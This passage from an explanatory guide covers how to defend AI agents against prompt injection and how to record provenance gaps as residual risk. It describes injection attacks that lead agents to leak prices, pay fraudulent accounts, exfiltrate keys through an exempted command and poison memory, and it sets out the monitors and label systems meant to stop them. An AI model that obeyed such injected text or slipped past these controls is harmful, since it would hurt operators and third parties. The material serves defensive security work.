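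Newer models can be better at resisting repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 computer-use scenarios after 200 attempts, although the attackers in the two tests may have differed.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many targets, as in Anthropic's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Agents running on the same model are likely to react to it similarly, so the attacker may fail almost everywhere or succeed at many companies at once.

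### False comfort or cheap protection

Critics argue that filters make operators feel safer than they are. Filters can't create the boundary between instructions and data that David C says language models lack, and the impossibility arguments suggest that some attacks will look exactly like legitimate requests. The stronger coding test on Fable 5.1 supports the critics. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but with 200 tries the attacker still breached 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. A manager who saw only the drop in successful attempts might give the agent access to more systems and leave the company less safe than it was without the filter.

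The value of a screen also varies by model. Against the same attacker, probes reduced the attack success rate on Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but on Claude Sonnet 5 by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. An operator can't assume that a filter that works well with one model will work as well with another.

One argument for filters is that most of the malicious injections Google found on the web looked amateurish. Stripping hidden text and running a small classifier take few resources and should stop many of these attempts. They also alert staff early to attempted attacks.

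That warning can matter more than the blocking. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, and the manufacturer suspends the sender at the first alarm. The attacker's chance of success is at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, however many attempts they planned. Without the alarm, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily switch to new addresses. Because some alarms will be false, an employee should review each suspension before an honest vendor loses an order.

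Filters are worth having for these reasons, as long as nobody relaxes other controls because of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise consider input controls only a partial mitigation for many common risks. For the manufacturer, a good screening result would justify fewer interruptions for staff who read vendors' emails, but not a higher payment limit for the agent.

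## Limiting what untrusted data can cause

The polite note in Norvik's invoice email passed every check on its wording. The manufacturer can still prevent the leak with a rule that the agent never sends one vendor's prices to another, regardless of any instructions in an email. Software can enforce this rule without anyone judging whether the note is malicious, because it only has to check that the prices are confidential and that the reply is going to Norvik.

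In information-flow control, software outside the model enforces rules on which data may influence which actions, based on where the data came from. The approach therefore depends on the operator's provenance records.

### Trust labels

A trust label records how far the operator trusts the source of a piece of data. Anything derived from that data inherits the label, and an output with several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them. When the purchasing agent summarises the manufacturer's purchasing policy together with a vendor's email, the whole summary is untrusted, even if every sentence in it comes from the policy. The rule is this strict because software cannot reliably determine which inputs shaped a language model's output.

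The idea is much older than language models. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set it out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which recent work on agents such as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) still cites. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels *A* and *B* have a join, written *A* ⊔ *B*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data may move only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own, and an output *y* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets

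label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ)

Trust and secrecy are separate, so a single scale from good to bad would not be enough. A web page is untrusted but public, while the manufacturer's price list is trusted but secret. Neither label is stricter than the other, and text that draws on both sources is untrusted and secret.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes more detailed labels. A trust label can list everyone who might have written the data, and combining two inputs merges their lists. A secrecy label can list everyone who is allowed to read the data, and the combined label keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose purchasing staff and Norvik may read Norvik's email, but only purchasing staff may read the other vendors' prices. Only purchasing staff may then read a reply based on both, so the software blocks the agent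 from sending it to Norvik.

### Tracing an email to the payment tool

An operator can apply the same idea during design, before any software enforces it. Singapore's June 2026 addendum on agentic AI describes a design exercise called taint tracing, in which designers mark each untrusted input as tainted and follow it through every component it can reach. Wherever a route ends in a harmful action, they choose a place to block it.

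Suppose an email that appears to come from Norvik gives a new bank account. It could lead to a wrong payment in at least six ways:

| Route from the email to a payment | Where to cut it |
|---|---|
| The agent copies the account number into the payment tool | Payment tool: accept only accounts in the vendor register |
| The agent changes the vendor register, and the payment tool reads the new number there | Register: only staff may change bank details, after phoning the vendor on a known number |
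| The agent saves the number as a note and uses it for a later order | Memory: block bank details |
| The agent passes the number to another agent that makes payments | Message between agents: send the label with the number |
| The agent tells an employee that the account has changed, and the employee approves the payment | Approval screen: show the account on file, the new one and the email it came from |
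| The email persuades the agent to pay a genuine invoice twice | Payment tool: check how much of the order remains unpaid |

Restricting the payment tool to account numbers in the register is useless if the agent can write to the register. The agent could add a stranger's account number, and the payment tool would then accept it. This restriction also doesn't help when the account is correct and an email has influenced only the decision to pay, so that case needs a different kind of restriction.

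The exercise covers only the routes that the designers think of, so they should repeat it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Enforcement while the agent runs

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that operators should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software called a reference monitor sits between the model and its tools and allows or rejects each action the model proposes. The monitor must check every action, and attackers must not be able to alter it or its rules.

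Restrictions on an agent can fail if they leave even one route unchecked. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a common network-testing command. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and leak them with that command.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for a monitor. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its details. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second rule limits the harm even after an injection has taken over the agent's decisions.

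An ordinary agent could do little under the first rule after reading a single email, because everything it proposed from then on would be untrusted. Recent designs therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models, following an earlier proposal by Willison. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to pay Norvik's latest invoice if it matches the order.

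1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or invoices. It writes a short Python program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, compares it with the order and pays if the two match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the total. This model has no tools, so a hidden instruction cannot make it send a payment or an email.
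4. The interpreter records the sources of each value and carries that record over to anything it computes from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the operator's policy. The policy might require the bank account to come from the vendor register.

An instruction in the invoice can make the quarantined model return a false total, but it cannot add a step to the program. It can still affect which planned steps run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the false total matches the order, the agent will pay.

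AgentDojo is the usual test for such designs. Researchers pair its 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals by planting injections in the data that tools return. A program checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack messaging setting on every model tested, even without a policy. ELBA, a newer design, did the same, although it lets the model that reads untrusted text use tools. Label rules restrict which tools that model can call after reading.

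CaMeL's planning model writes its program before seeing any data, so it needs exact documentation of what each tool returns and can't change the plan when something unexpected turns up. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL is also much slower than prompts and filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

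### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see more. The model works step by step and reads trusted tool results directly. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if reading it would lower the conversation's trust label. For instance, the model can read an email's trusted fields but receives the body only as a variable name, which it can pass to another tool.

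Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email contains. The planner can then have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. An attacker can't fit an instruction into so little, so the operator may decide to let the answer influence an action, although the attacker can still cause the wrong answer.

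Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without these restricted answers. The first five rows show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
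| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks. Without them, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES. Hiding data recovered some of the work that the checks had blocked, but the full system still completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

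The labels in this test also fitted the attacks unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. An operator has to choose labels without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

### Checking the origin of each value

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the details that make an action dangerous, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the agent starts work, a separate model, which never sees outside content, reads the user's request and sets a rule for where each of these details may come from. This design avoids tracking data through the agent's model.

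When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software checks whether the recipient's account number appears, complete and unaltered, in a permitted source. Permitted sources can include the user's request, messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected records such as past transactions. An attacker can't change the result of the check for a given account number by rewording an injection. The agent can still read everything and change its plan as it goes.

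Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, a system-level defence, on AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks and requires more replanning than its predecessor, AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without attacks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. ROPE reduced attack success to 0.3% and task completion to 36.7%. With three other system-level defences, the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks, and with CaMeL it completed none. Attacks that adapted to ROPE were little more successful than fixed ones.

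Setting the rules separately for each task matters. When every sensitive value had to come from the user's request, the agent completed only 18.3% of tasks. When any value it had read was acceptable, 30.6% of attacks succeeded. The model that sets the rules matters too. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8, and attack success rose to as much as 5.8% when a cheaper model set the rules. Forbidding the cheaper models to loosen the default rules cut attack success to zero, but task completion fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

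If an employee tells the agent to use the account in Norvik's email, ROPE could still accept an account number from an intruder who controls Norvik's mailbox, so the phone call remains necessary.

### Source labels inside the model

All of these designs leave the model unchanged. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) instead build source labels into the model, which partly addresses David C's complaint that language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. The application labels each token as operator instructions, the model's own earlier output, user input or outside content.

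Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token affects the current one. In simplified form, the score between tokens *i* and *j* depends only on their internal representations, *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, which are lists of *d* numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a learned term that depends on the labels *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ:

score(*i*, *j*) = *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ / √*d* + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

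The extra term is strongly negative when the model is writing its answer and token *j* comes from outside content, and it stays near zero for the user's input. The model exponentiates scores to get weights, so a term of −2, for example, would cut an outside token's weight relative to the others to about 14% of its former value. Two other components mark each token's label at the start and keep that signal from fading in later layers.

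After further training, the modified models had near-zero attack success rates on four sets of indirect injections and followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. They also resisted attackers who knew the model's parameters. However, a learned boundary offers no guarantee comparable to a fixed rule at the payment tool. An operator that rents a closed model also cannot add this boundary.

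### The Rule of Two

Many operators will not build any of this. Meta proposed a simpler limit in 2025, the Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property also covers changes such as deleting a file or placing an order.

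The purchasing agent has all three, because it reads vendors' emails, knows confidential prices and makes payments. The manufacturer could split it into two agents. One would read emails and copy invoices into fixed fields, with no access to prices or payments. The other would compare the fields with the order and pay, without reading any emails.

The Rule of Two is attractive mainly because a manager can apply it with a list of the agent's tools. But it is based on an agent's abilities and doesn't account for where the data goes. If the first agent can put free text in a "notes" field, the second agent still reads untrusted input. Two properties can also be enough for harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can publish posts might publish a stranger's lies without touching any private data.

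### Approval by a person

Asking a person to approve an action is the oldest limit and the easiest to add, but Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them, and of attackers who deceive the approver instead of the agent. If the purchasing agent made 300 tool calls a day and each approval took 30 seconds, an employee would spend two and a half hours a day on approvals. If the employee had to approve only new bank accounts, which might come up twice a week, they could give each one proper attention.

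The approver also has to see the right information. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user confirmed a message that the window did not fully show. The manufacturer's approval screen should display the exact amount and account, with the source of each. Ordinary software should fill in these details, because a summary by the agent could repeat the attacker's claims.

Approval thresholds should apply to running totals as well as single payments. If payments above €1,000 require approval, an attacker can submit ten invoices for €900 each, so the payment software should also limit the total each vendor can receive in a week without approval.

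Some decisions need a person even if the model is perfect. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to summarise all "urgent" emails, where only the user knows what counts as urgent. In another of its examples, a coding agent reads advice to install a package that looks relevant but may be malicious. People follow such advice too, so the organisation has to decide how much of this risk to accept.

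### When labels spread

Under the lowest-trust rule, labels only get stricter, so an agent that has read one web page may still be unable to pay anyone hours later. Researchers call this label creep, and it is the most common practical complaint about information-flow control.

In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES-style tracking raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data was present but had not reached the action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases where the data had influenced the agent's choices without appearing in the action itself. Costa and colleagues accept such misses because blocking every indirect influence would rule out most useful work. The tracker introduced in *Ghost in the Agent* raised one false alarm and missed three indirect cases, but it examines runs only after they finish, so it can't stop an action such as a payment.

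Labels can be tracked more precisely while the agent runs, at some risk. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In a test on AgentDojo with a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. No attack got past the policy in that test, but an attacker would look for cases where the method misses an influence.

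A system's layout can also limit how far a restrictive label spreads. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents, without any language model, on tasks of 20 tool calls. In teams of five with four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator exposed about 5 percentage points more of the calls to a restrictive label than direct messages did. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents and dividing the work among more agents both reduced the spread, but no layout prevented it entirely. Larger teams also have more connections to monitor. If every agent can message every other, a team of five has 10 connections and a team of 20 has 190.

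Somebody therefore has to remove the "untrusted" label from some data eventually. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested an audited procedure for doing this. It raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%, and none of the attacks in their small test succeeded. The result depends on clearing only the data that has been checked. When an employee has confirmed Norvik's new account by phone, the software should mark that account number as trusted and leave the rest of the email untrusted.

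### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Some useful tasks require an agent to act on information that only an outsider has. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it, following the instructions on the bill. The payee's account appeared only there. ROPE blocked the payment, although nobody was attacking, because it could not distinguish the genuine account from one inserted by an attacker. This kind of refusal occurred in 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something.

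AgentDojo does not reveal much of this problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy after seeing some data. A design with a fixed plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo but complete none of the tasks in a less predictable set, as happened with CaMeL on AgentDyn.

One defence lets outside content fill in the details of an action but not authorise it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a system that works this way. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name but may not add a second recipient. SARA kept attack success to 0.63% or less in its four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It relies partly on a language model's judgement of what the user authorised, so it offers less certainty than fixed rules.

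The other solution is to get the missing fact from somewhere else. For example, the user can type in the electricity company's account once, and the agent can use it every month. This takes a few minutes for a regular bill, but it isn't practical for an agent that deals with new firms all day.

### Labels lost in memory and between agents

A provenance label only helps while software keeps it attached to the data. In an attack called SpAIware, a malicious web page or document planted instructions in the saved memories of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app treated those memories as the user's own preferences and sent later conversations to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack partly to letting outside data into storage that the system trusted.

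Agents can lose labels when they delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator never let that data affect its own plan, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

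Their remedy gives each request two parts, a trusted instruction and a set of labelled variables that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
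| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with labels passed between agents | 0.0% |

Every attack that beat the separate CaMeL agents exploited the gap between them. Closing that gap lowered the average task success rate on the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so they are now too weak to rank the strongest models.

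Passing labels along is harder when one agent in the chain belongs to another organisation or has been taken over, because that agent can strip a label or attach a false one. In a design by Yocam and colleagues, the layer that connects agents to tools signs each label with a key that no agent holds, and keeps its own record of what each agent has read. In their tests, an attack that hid instructions in images always succeeded without a defence and never succeeded with this one. Ordinary tracking worked within one system but failed when a label passed through a compromised agent. The manufacturer can sign labels among its own agents, but it doesn't control a vendor's sales agent, so it should label everything from that agent as untrusted.

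Saved data needs a similar rule. Ma and colleagues prove that trusted records stay trustworthy if a tool can write a value to them only after a check at least as strict as the one required for any later use of that value. The purchasing agent, for example, would need the same phone call before saving a note about a vendor's bank account as it would before paying into that account.

### False data in a permitted action

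Even perfect labels can't stop every attack, because an agent can use an attacker's information in an action it is allowed to take. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the agent took no forbidden action, but its reply to the user recommended the attacker's hotel. In 21, it sent the attacker's content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive detail be determined entirely by content that the attacker could write.

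Costa and colleagues require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body, and accept that the agent's summary of an email may be wrong. A stricter policy could require every part of the message to come from trusted data, but the agent could then no longer forward such summaries, which is one of the main reasons to have it.

For payments, the manufacturer can narrow this gap by relying on its own records of amounts and bank accounts. A false delivery date or a fake review is harder to deal with because the manufacturer has no record to check it against. The manufacturer can label the agent's vendor recommendation as based on untrusted sources and have an employee choose the vendor, but the employee may know no more about the vendor than the agent does.

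## Recording provenance gaps as residual risk

When neither the agent nor an employee can check a claim, the manufacturer has to decide whether to act on it anyway. It faces this decision with every rating in its company-risk feed, because the data firm will not name the news articles it relies on. Such gaps are common. The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC, 2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on AI components outside their direct control, which makes it hard to trace provenance and establish who is accountable. An operator that uses a source despite a gap should write down what it doesn't know, what it has done about the gap and who accepted the remaining risk.

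### Terms from risk management

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST publication (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation would face if its managers did nothing to reduce it, and residual risk as what remains after they have acted. For the company-risk feed, the inherent risk is what could happen if the manufacturer trusted every rating. The residual risk is what could still happen now that an employee has to approve each new vendor.

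Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation will broadly accept in pursuit of its goals. The manufacturer's directors might accept small losses to fraud in return for faster purchasing. Quinn and colleagues advise senior managers to add risk tolerances, with measurable limits where possible, such as £10,000 a year. (The manufacturer keeps its accounts in pounds, although it pays Norvik in euros.)

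A compensating control makes up for a weakness in another control. HITRUST's *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* repeats a stricter NIST definition, which requires the substitute to give protection comparable to that of the control it replaces. Phoning a new vendor partly makes up for not seeing the news articles. It would not meet the NIST definition, because a call can confirm who the vendor is but not whether it is solvent.

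### Why a gap is not a probability

An unknown source is a gap in the manufacturer's knowledge and does not by itself show how likely harm is. A data firm may keep its sources secret only to stop competitors from copying them, and a firm that names every source may still pass on false reports. The probability of harm depends on other facts, such as how many fraudsters try to influence the ratings. Not knowing the sources widens the range of probabilities that the manufacturer has to take seriously.

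A provider's refusal to name its sources can still be weak evidence that a data feed is unreliable. Suppose that 10% of feeds are unreliable, and that providers withhold the sources of 80% of the unreliable feeds and 40% of the reliable ones. Out of 100 feeds, 44 would have undisclosed sources, and 8 of those would be unreliable. A feed with undisclosed sources would then have about an 18% chance of being unreliable, which is higher than the overall 10% but far from proof.

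A manager can't assess an entry that reads only "sources unknown". Quinn and colleagues make a similar point about the statement "I'm worried about floods". They ask for a scenario that covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make harm possible, the assets affected and the result. For the feed, the scenario might be that a fraudster plants favourable news stories about a company they control, and the data firm's language model summarises them as fact. The resulting good rating helps persuade an employee to pay the company £20,000 in advance for parts that never arrive.

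### What the guidance requires

The most direct rule, in ETSI's standard EN 304 223, lets operators use a poorly documented component if they justify the decision in writing, reduce the risk and inform users (provisions 5.2.3-2 to 5.2.3-2.2). The standard does not define "component", so an operator could argue that the rule doesn't cover a live data feed. But a feed can influence an agent's decisions as much as software can, so the same precautions make sense.

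The rule does not specify who must approve the component, for how long, or how much risk is acceptable. Elsewhere, ETSI tells operators to choose controls that fit their own risk tolerance, taking cost into account (5.1.3-1.3). It also recommends continuous monitoring and warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls (5.1.3-4).

IMDA likewise expects some risk to remain after an operator has chosen a suitable task for an agent and limited what the agent can do. It leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Singapore's June 2026 addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, adds that organisations should repeat this evaluation throughout a system's life, according to *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

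### Choosing a response

An operator that finds a provenance gap can refuse the source, obtain the missing evidence, restrict how the agent uses the source, add controls or accept the risk. It will often combine several of these.

Refusing a source makes sense when the possible harm is severe and a better source exists. In a May 2025 guide to an earlier version of its standard, ETSI gives the example of a chatbot's developers who change model providers after the original provider would not agree to contract terms on matters such as encryption and retraining on customer data. But if the manufacturer dropped the feed, its agent might rely more on web reviews, whose writers are even harder to identify.

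Evidence is worth obtaining if it could change a decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to base their questions and requirements for vendors on the risks in the AI supply chain. The manufacturer has done this and obtained registry references, but not the news articles. It could offer to pay for links to the articles, but they would be of little use if staff would make the same checks on every new vendor whatever the articles said.

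Restricting a source lets the operator keep some of its benefit. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, rates each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to repair faulty connections, and never makes security changes. The manufacturer already restricts its feed in a similar way: a rating can pause an order but cannot approve a vendor.

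Further controls can reduce the chance of harm or its size. An operator can also transfer part of the cost, for example through insurance, although Quinn and colleagues note that insurance cannot restore customers' trust.

Quinn and colleagues reserve acceptance for risks already within the organisation's tolerance. Their sample register, a list of risks and responses, includes the theft of a computer from a reception area. The organisation accepts this risk and spends nothing on it, but the entry still has a named owner and stays open. A manager's signature does not reduce a risk that exceeds the tolerance, so the operator has to restrict the source further, add controls or stop using the source.

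### Estimating the loss

Consider an invented illustration. The agent looks up 24,000 ratings a year, and fraudsters have manipulated somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them. The manufacturer's checks stop 90% of the manipulated ratings from causing a loss, and each of the others costs £20,000. If *r* is the manipulation rate, the expected yearly loss is

24,000 × *r* × (1 − 0.9) × £20,000 = £48,000,000 × *r*

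| | Rate of 1 in 100,000 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated ratings a year | 0.24 | 24 |
| Ratings that get past the checks | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| Expected yearly loss without checks (inherent risk) | £4,800 | £480,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with checks (residual risk) | £480 | £48,000 |

The manufacturer would lose £20,000 about once every 42 years at the lower rate and more than twice a year at the higher rate. The calculation probably overstates the loss, because many ratings never lead to an order.

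The manufacturer should record the whole range of losses, from £480 to £48,000, because reporting a single figure would hide how little it knows. The midpoint is £24,240, but a middling rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a loss of £4,800, and either could pass for a best estimate. Quinn and colleagues also warn that people tend to be overconfident about threats and to focus on dangers they have recently heard about. A manager who has just read about a similar fraud may choose too high a rate.

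### Capping the loss

The manufacturer could try to narrow the range by checking a random sample of ratings. If staff check *N* ratings and find none manipulated, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours at ten minutes each, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks, or twelve and a half years of lookups. Staff would also have to recognise a manipulated rating without seeing the articles behind it. Even a perfect study would describe only past ratings, and a fraudster could start manipulating new ones the next day.

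Limiting the possible loss is easier. If the payment software caps advance payments to a new vendor at £2,000 until its first delivery arrives, the expected yearly loss falls to between £48 and £4,800. The manufacturer still doesn't know the manipulation rate, but a wrong estimate would cost it much less.

A cap has a cost, because some honest vendors offer discounts for advance payment or won't start work without it. If the manufacturer loses £3,000 a year in discounts, the cap saves money overall if more than about 1 in 14,400 ratings are manipulated. Staff then only have to judge whether the rate is above that figure. If they can't tell, the manufacturer may still prefer a predictable cost of £3,000 to the risk of several £20,000 losses in one year.

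The manufacturer also needs a limit on total advance payments to unproven vendors, since a fraudster could set up twenty companies and collect £2,000 through each. It could set this limit at £10,000, counting any money already lost. The limit would also help if one compromised news site distorted dozens of ratings in the same week, a risk that an average over many years would not reveal.

### When attackers adapt

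The 90% figure may not last, because attackers can look for whatever the checks miss. Suppose fraudsters use ten methods equally often and the checks block all but one, stopping 90% of attempts. If every fraudster switches to the remaining method, the checks stop nothing, and without the cap the expected loss rises tenfold to between £4,800 and £480,000. Adaptive attackers have defeated published defences against prompt injection in a similar way.

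Even a smaller change, such as the checks stopping 80% of manipulated ratings instead of 90%, lets twice as many through and doubles the expected loss. The manipulation rate may also rise, because other people copy a fraud that works.

The cap is more dependable because the payment software can enforce it without recognising a fraud. If every other check failed, the £2,000 cap alone would keep the expected loss between £480 and £48,000, the same range as with working checks and no cap. The £10,000 limit on the total would stop payments well before the loss reached the top of that range.

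### The register entry

The manufacturer adopts both limits and records the gap as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | PG-07, 4 December 2026 |
| Source and use | Company-risk feed; the agent uses its ratings to screen new vendors and pause orders |
| What is unknown | Which news articles influenced each rating, who wrote them, and whether the data firm's language model summarised them correctly |
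| Attempts to find out | The data firm supplied registry references but refused links to articles and an audit |
| What could go wrong | Planted stories lead to a good rating, and the manufacturer pays a fraudulent vendor. False stories lead to a bad rating, and a sound vendor loses an order |
| Reason for using it | Two competing feeds also keep their news sources secret, and staff can't research every vendor by hand |
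| Controls | An employee checks the public register and phones each new vendor before approving it. Advance payments may not exceed £2,000 per new vendor or £10,000 in total. Staff test 60 ratings every six months |
| Expected yearly loss to the manufacturer | £48 to £4,800 if the checks stop 90% of manipulated ratings |
| Largest loss in advance payments before a review | £10,000 |
| Decision | Use the feed with these controls and accept the remaining financial risk, which is within the tolerance of £10,000 a year |
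| Owner | Purchasing manager |
| Approver | Finance director |
| Notice to users | Purchasing staff see "news sources not disclosed" beside each rating |
| Expiry date | 4 June 2027. Unless the finance director renews the entry, the agent stops using the feed |
| Events that reopen it | The data firm changes its method or owner, or reports false ratings; a test finds a missed insolvency; a vendor keeps an advance payment without delivering; someone proposes a higher payment limit or more authority for the agent; another supplier offers a feed with named sources |

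The owner monitors the risk and keeps the controls working, while the approver decides whether the company should accept the risk. The purchasing manager benefits from quick approvals, so someone else should make that decision. Quinn and colleagues describe a similar division in US federal agencies, where one official may be responsible for a system's risks and another accountable for them. They also suggest setting money aside for accepted risks, so the finance director could reserve £10,000 for this one.

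The expiry date matters because the agent loses access to the feed if nobody acts. If the only consequence were a reminder email, a busy manager could ignore it and the acceptance would become permanent.

### A signature on an unexamined risk

Accepting a risk can become a formality. It is often the cheapest response in the short term, and a manager who wants a product has a reason to call its risks tolerable. The approver may know little about the technology and sign because the form is complete.

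In an example from ETSI's 2025 guide, a company that makes fraud-detection software finds a model on a public website that produces fewer false alarms than any other. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't provide more details. The company justifies its choice by citing comparative tests and the advantage that fewer false alarms would give it over competitors. But the tests can't show who trained the model or on what data, and a model with a backdoor might do equally well on them.

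Besides writing a justification, the company in ETSI's example scans the model for attacks hidden in its files, tests it with adversarial inputs and starts with low-risk use cases under close monitoring. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing, which might fill part of the provenance gap. A justification alone would have met the duty to document the decision, but the company would have learned nothing about the model's origin from writing it.

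Acceptance means more when the approver asks the owner to explain the scenario, the largest possible loss and what evidence would lead the company to drop the source. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, to detect whether they have come to trust it too much. The company can use the same measures to check approvers, for example to identify a finance director who approved 60 risk entries in an hour and rejected none.

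Small accepted risks also add up. If forty managers each accept a gap with an expected annual loss of £5,000, the company faces an expected loss of £200,000 a year that nobody approved as a whole. Quinn and colleagues recommend combining registers across an organisation so that senior managers can see the total.

These weaknesses are reasons to improve the entries rather than stop writing them. The manufacturer would have the same gap without a register, but fewer people would know about it. If the data firm admits in March that some ratings were false, staff can use the entry to see which decisions the feed influenced and which controls should have caught the errors. A new purchasing manager can learn why the £2,000 cap exists before removing it. If several entries concern the same data firm, the manufacturer has a stronger case for demanding that the firm disclose its sources.

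A written list of provenance gaps could help an attacker, and managers may fear that it will be used against them later. The manufacturer can tell its purchasing staff what is unknown and how to report a suspicious rating, while restricting access to details such as the exact payment limits.

### Harm to people who did not accept the risk

A more serious criticism is that the people who accept a risk may not be the ones it harms. Suppose a competitor plants false stories about a small, solvent vendor, and the feed gives the vendor a bad rating. The manufacturer buys elsewhere and loses perhaps £50 from the delay, while the vendor loses an order worth £15,000. The expected loss in the register includes at most the £50.

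The guidance only partly addresses this. Quinn and colleagues define cybersecurity risk to include harm to individuals and other organisations, but risk appetite describes what the organisation itself will accept. ETSI's duty to share the written justification covers the system's users. The vendor doesn't use the manufacturer's agent, so this duty would not entitle it to learn about the gap.

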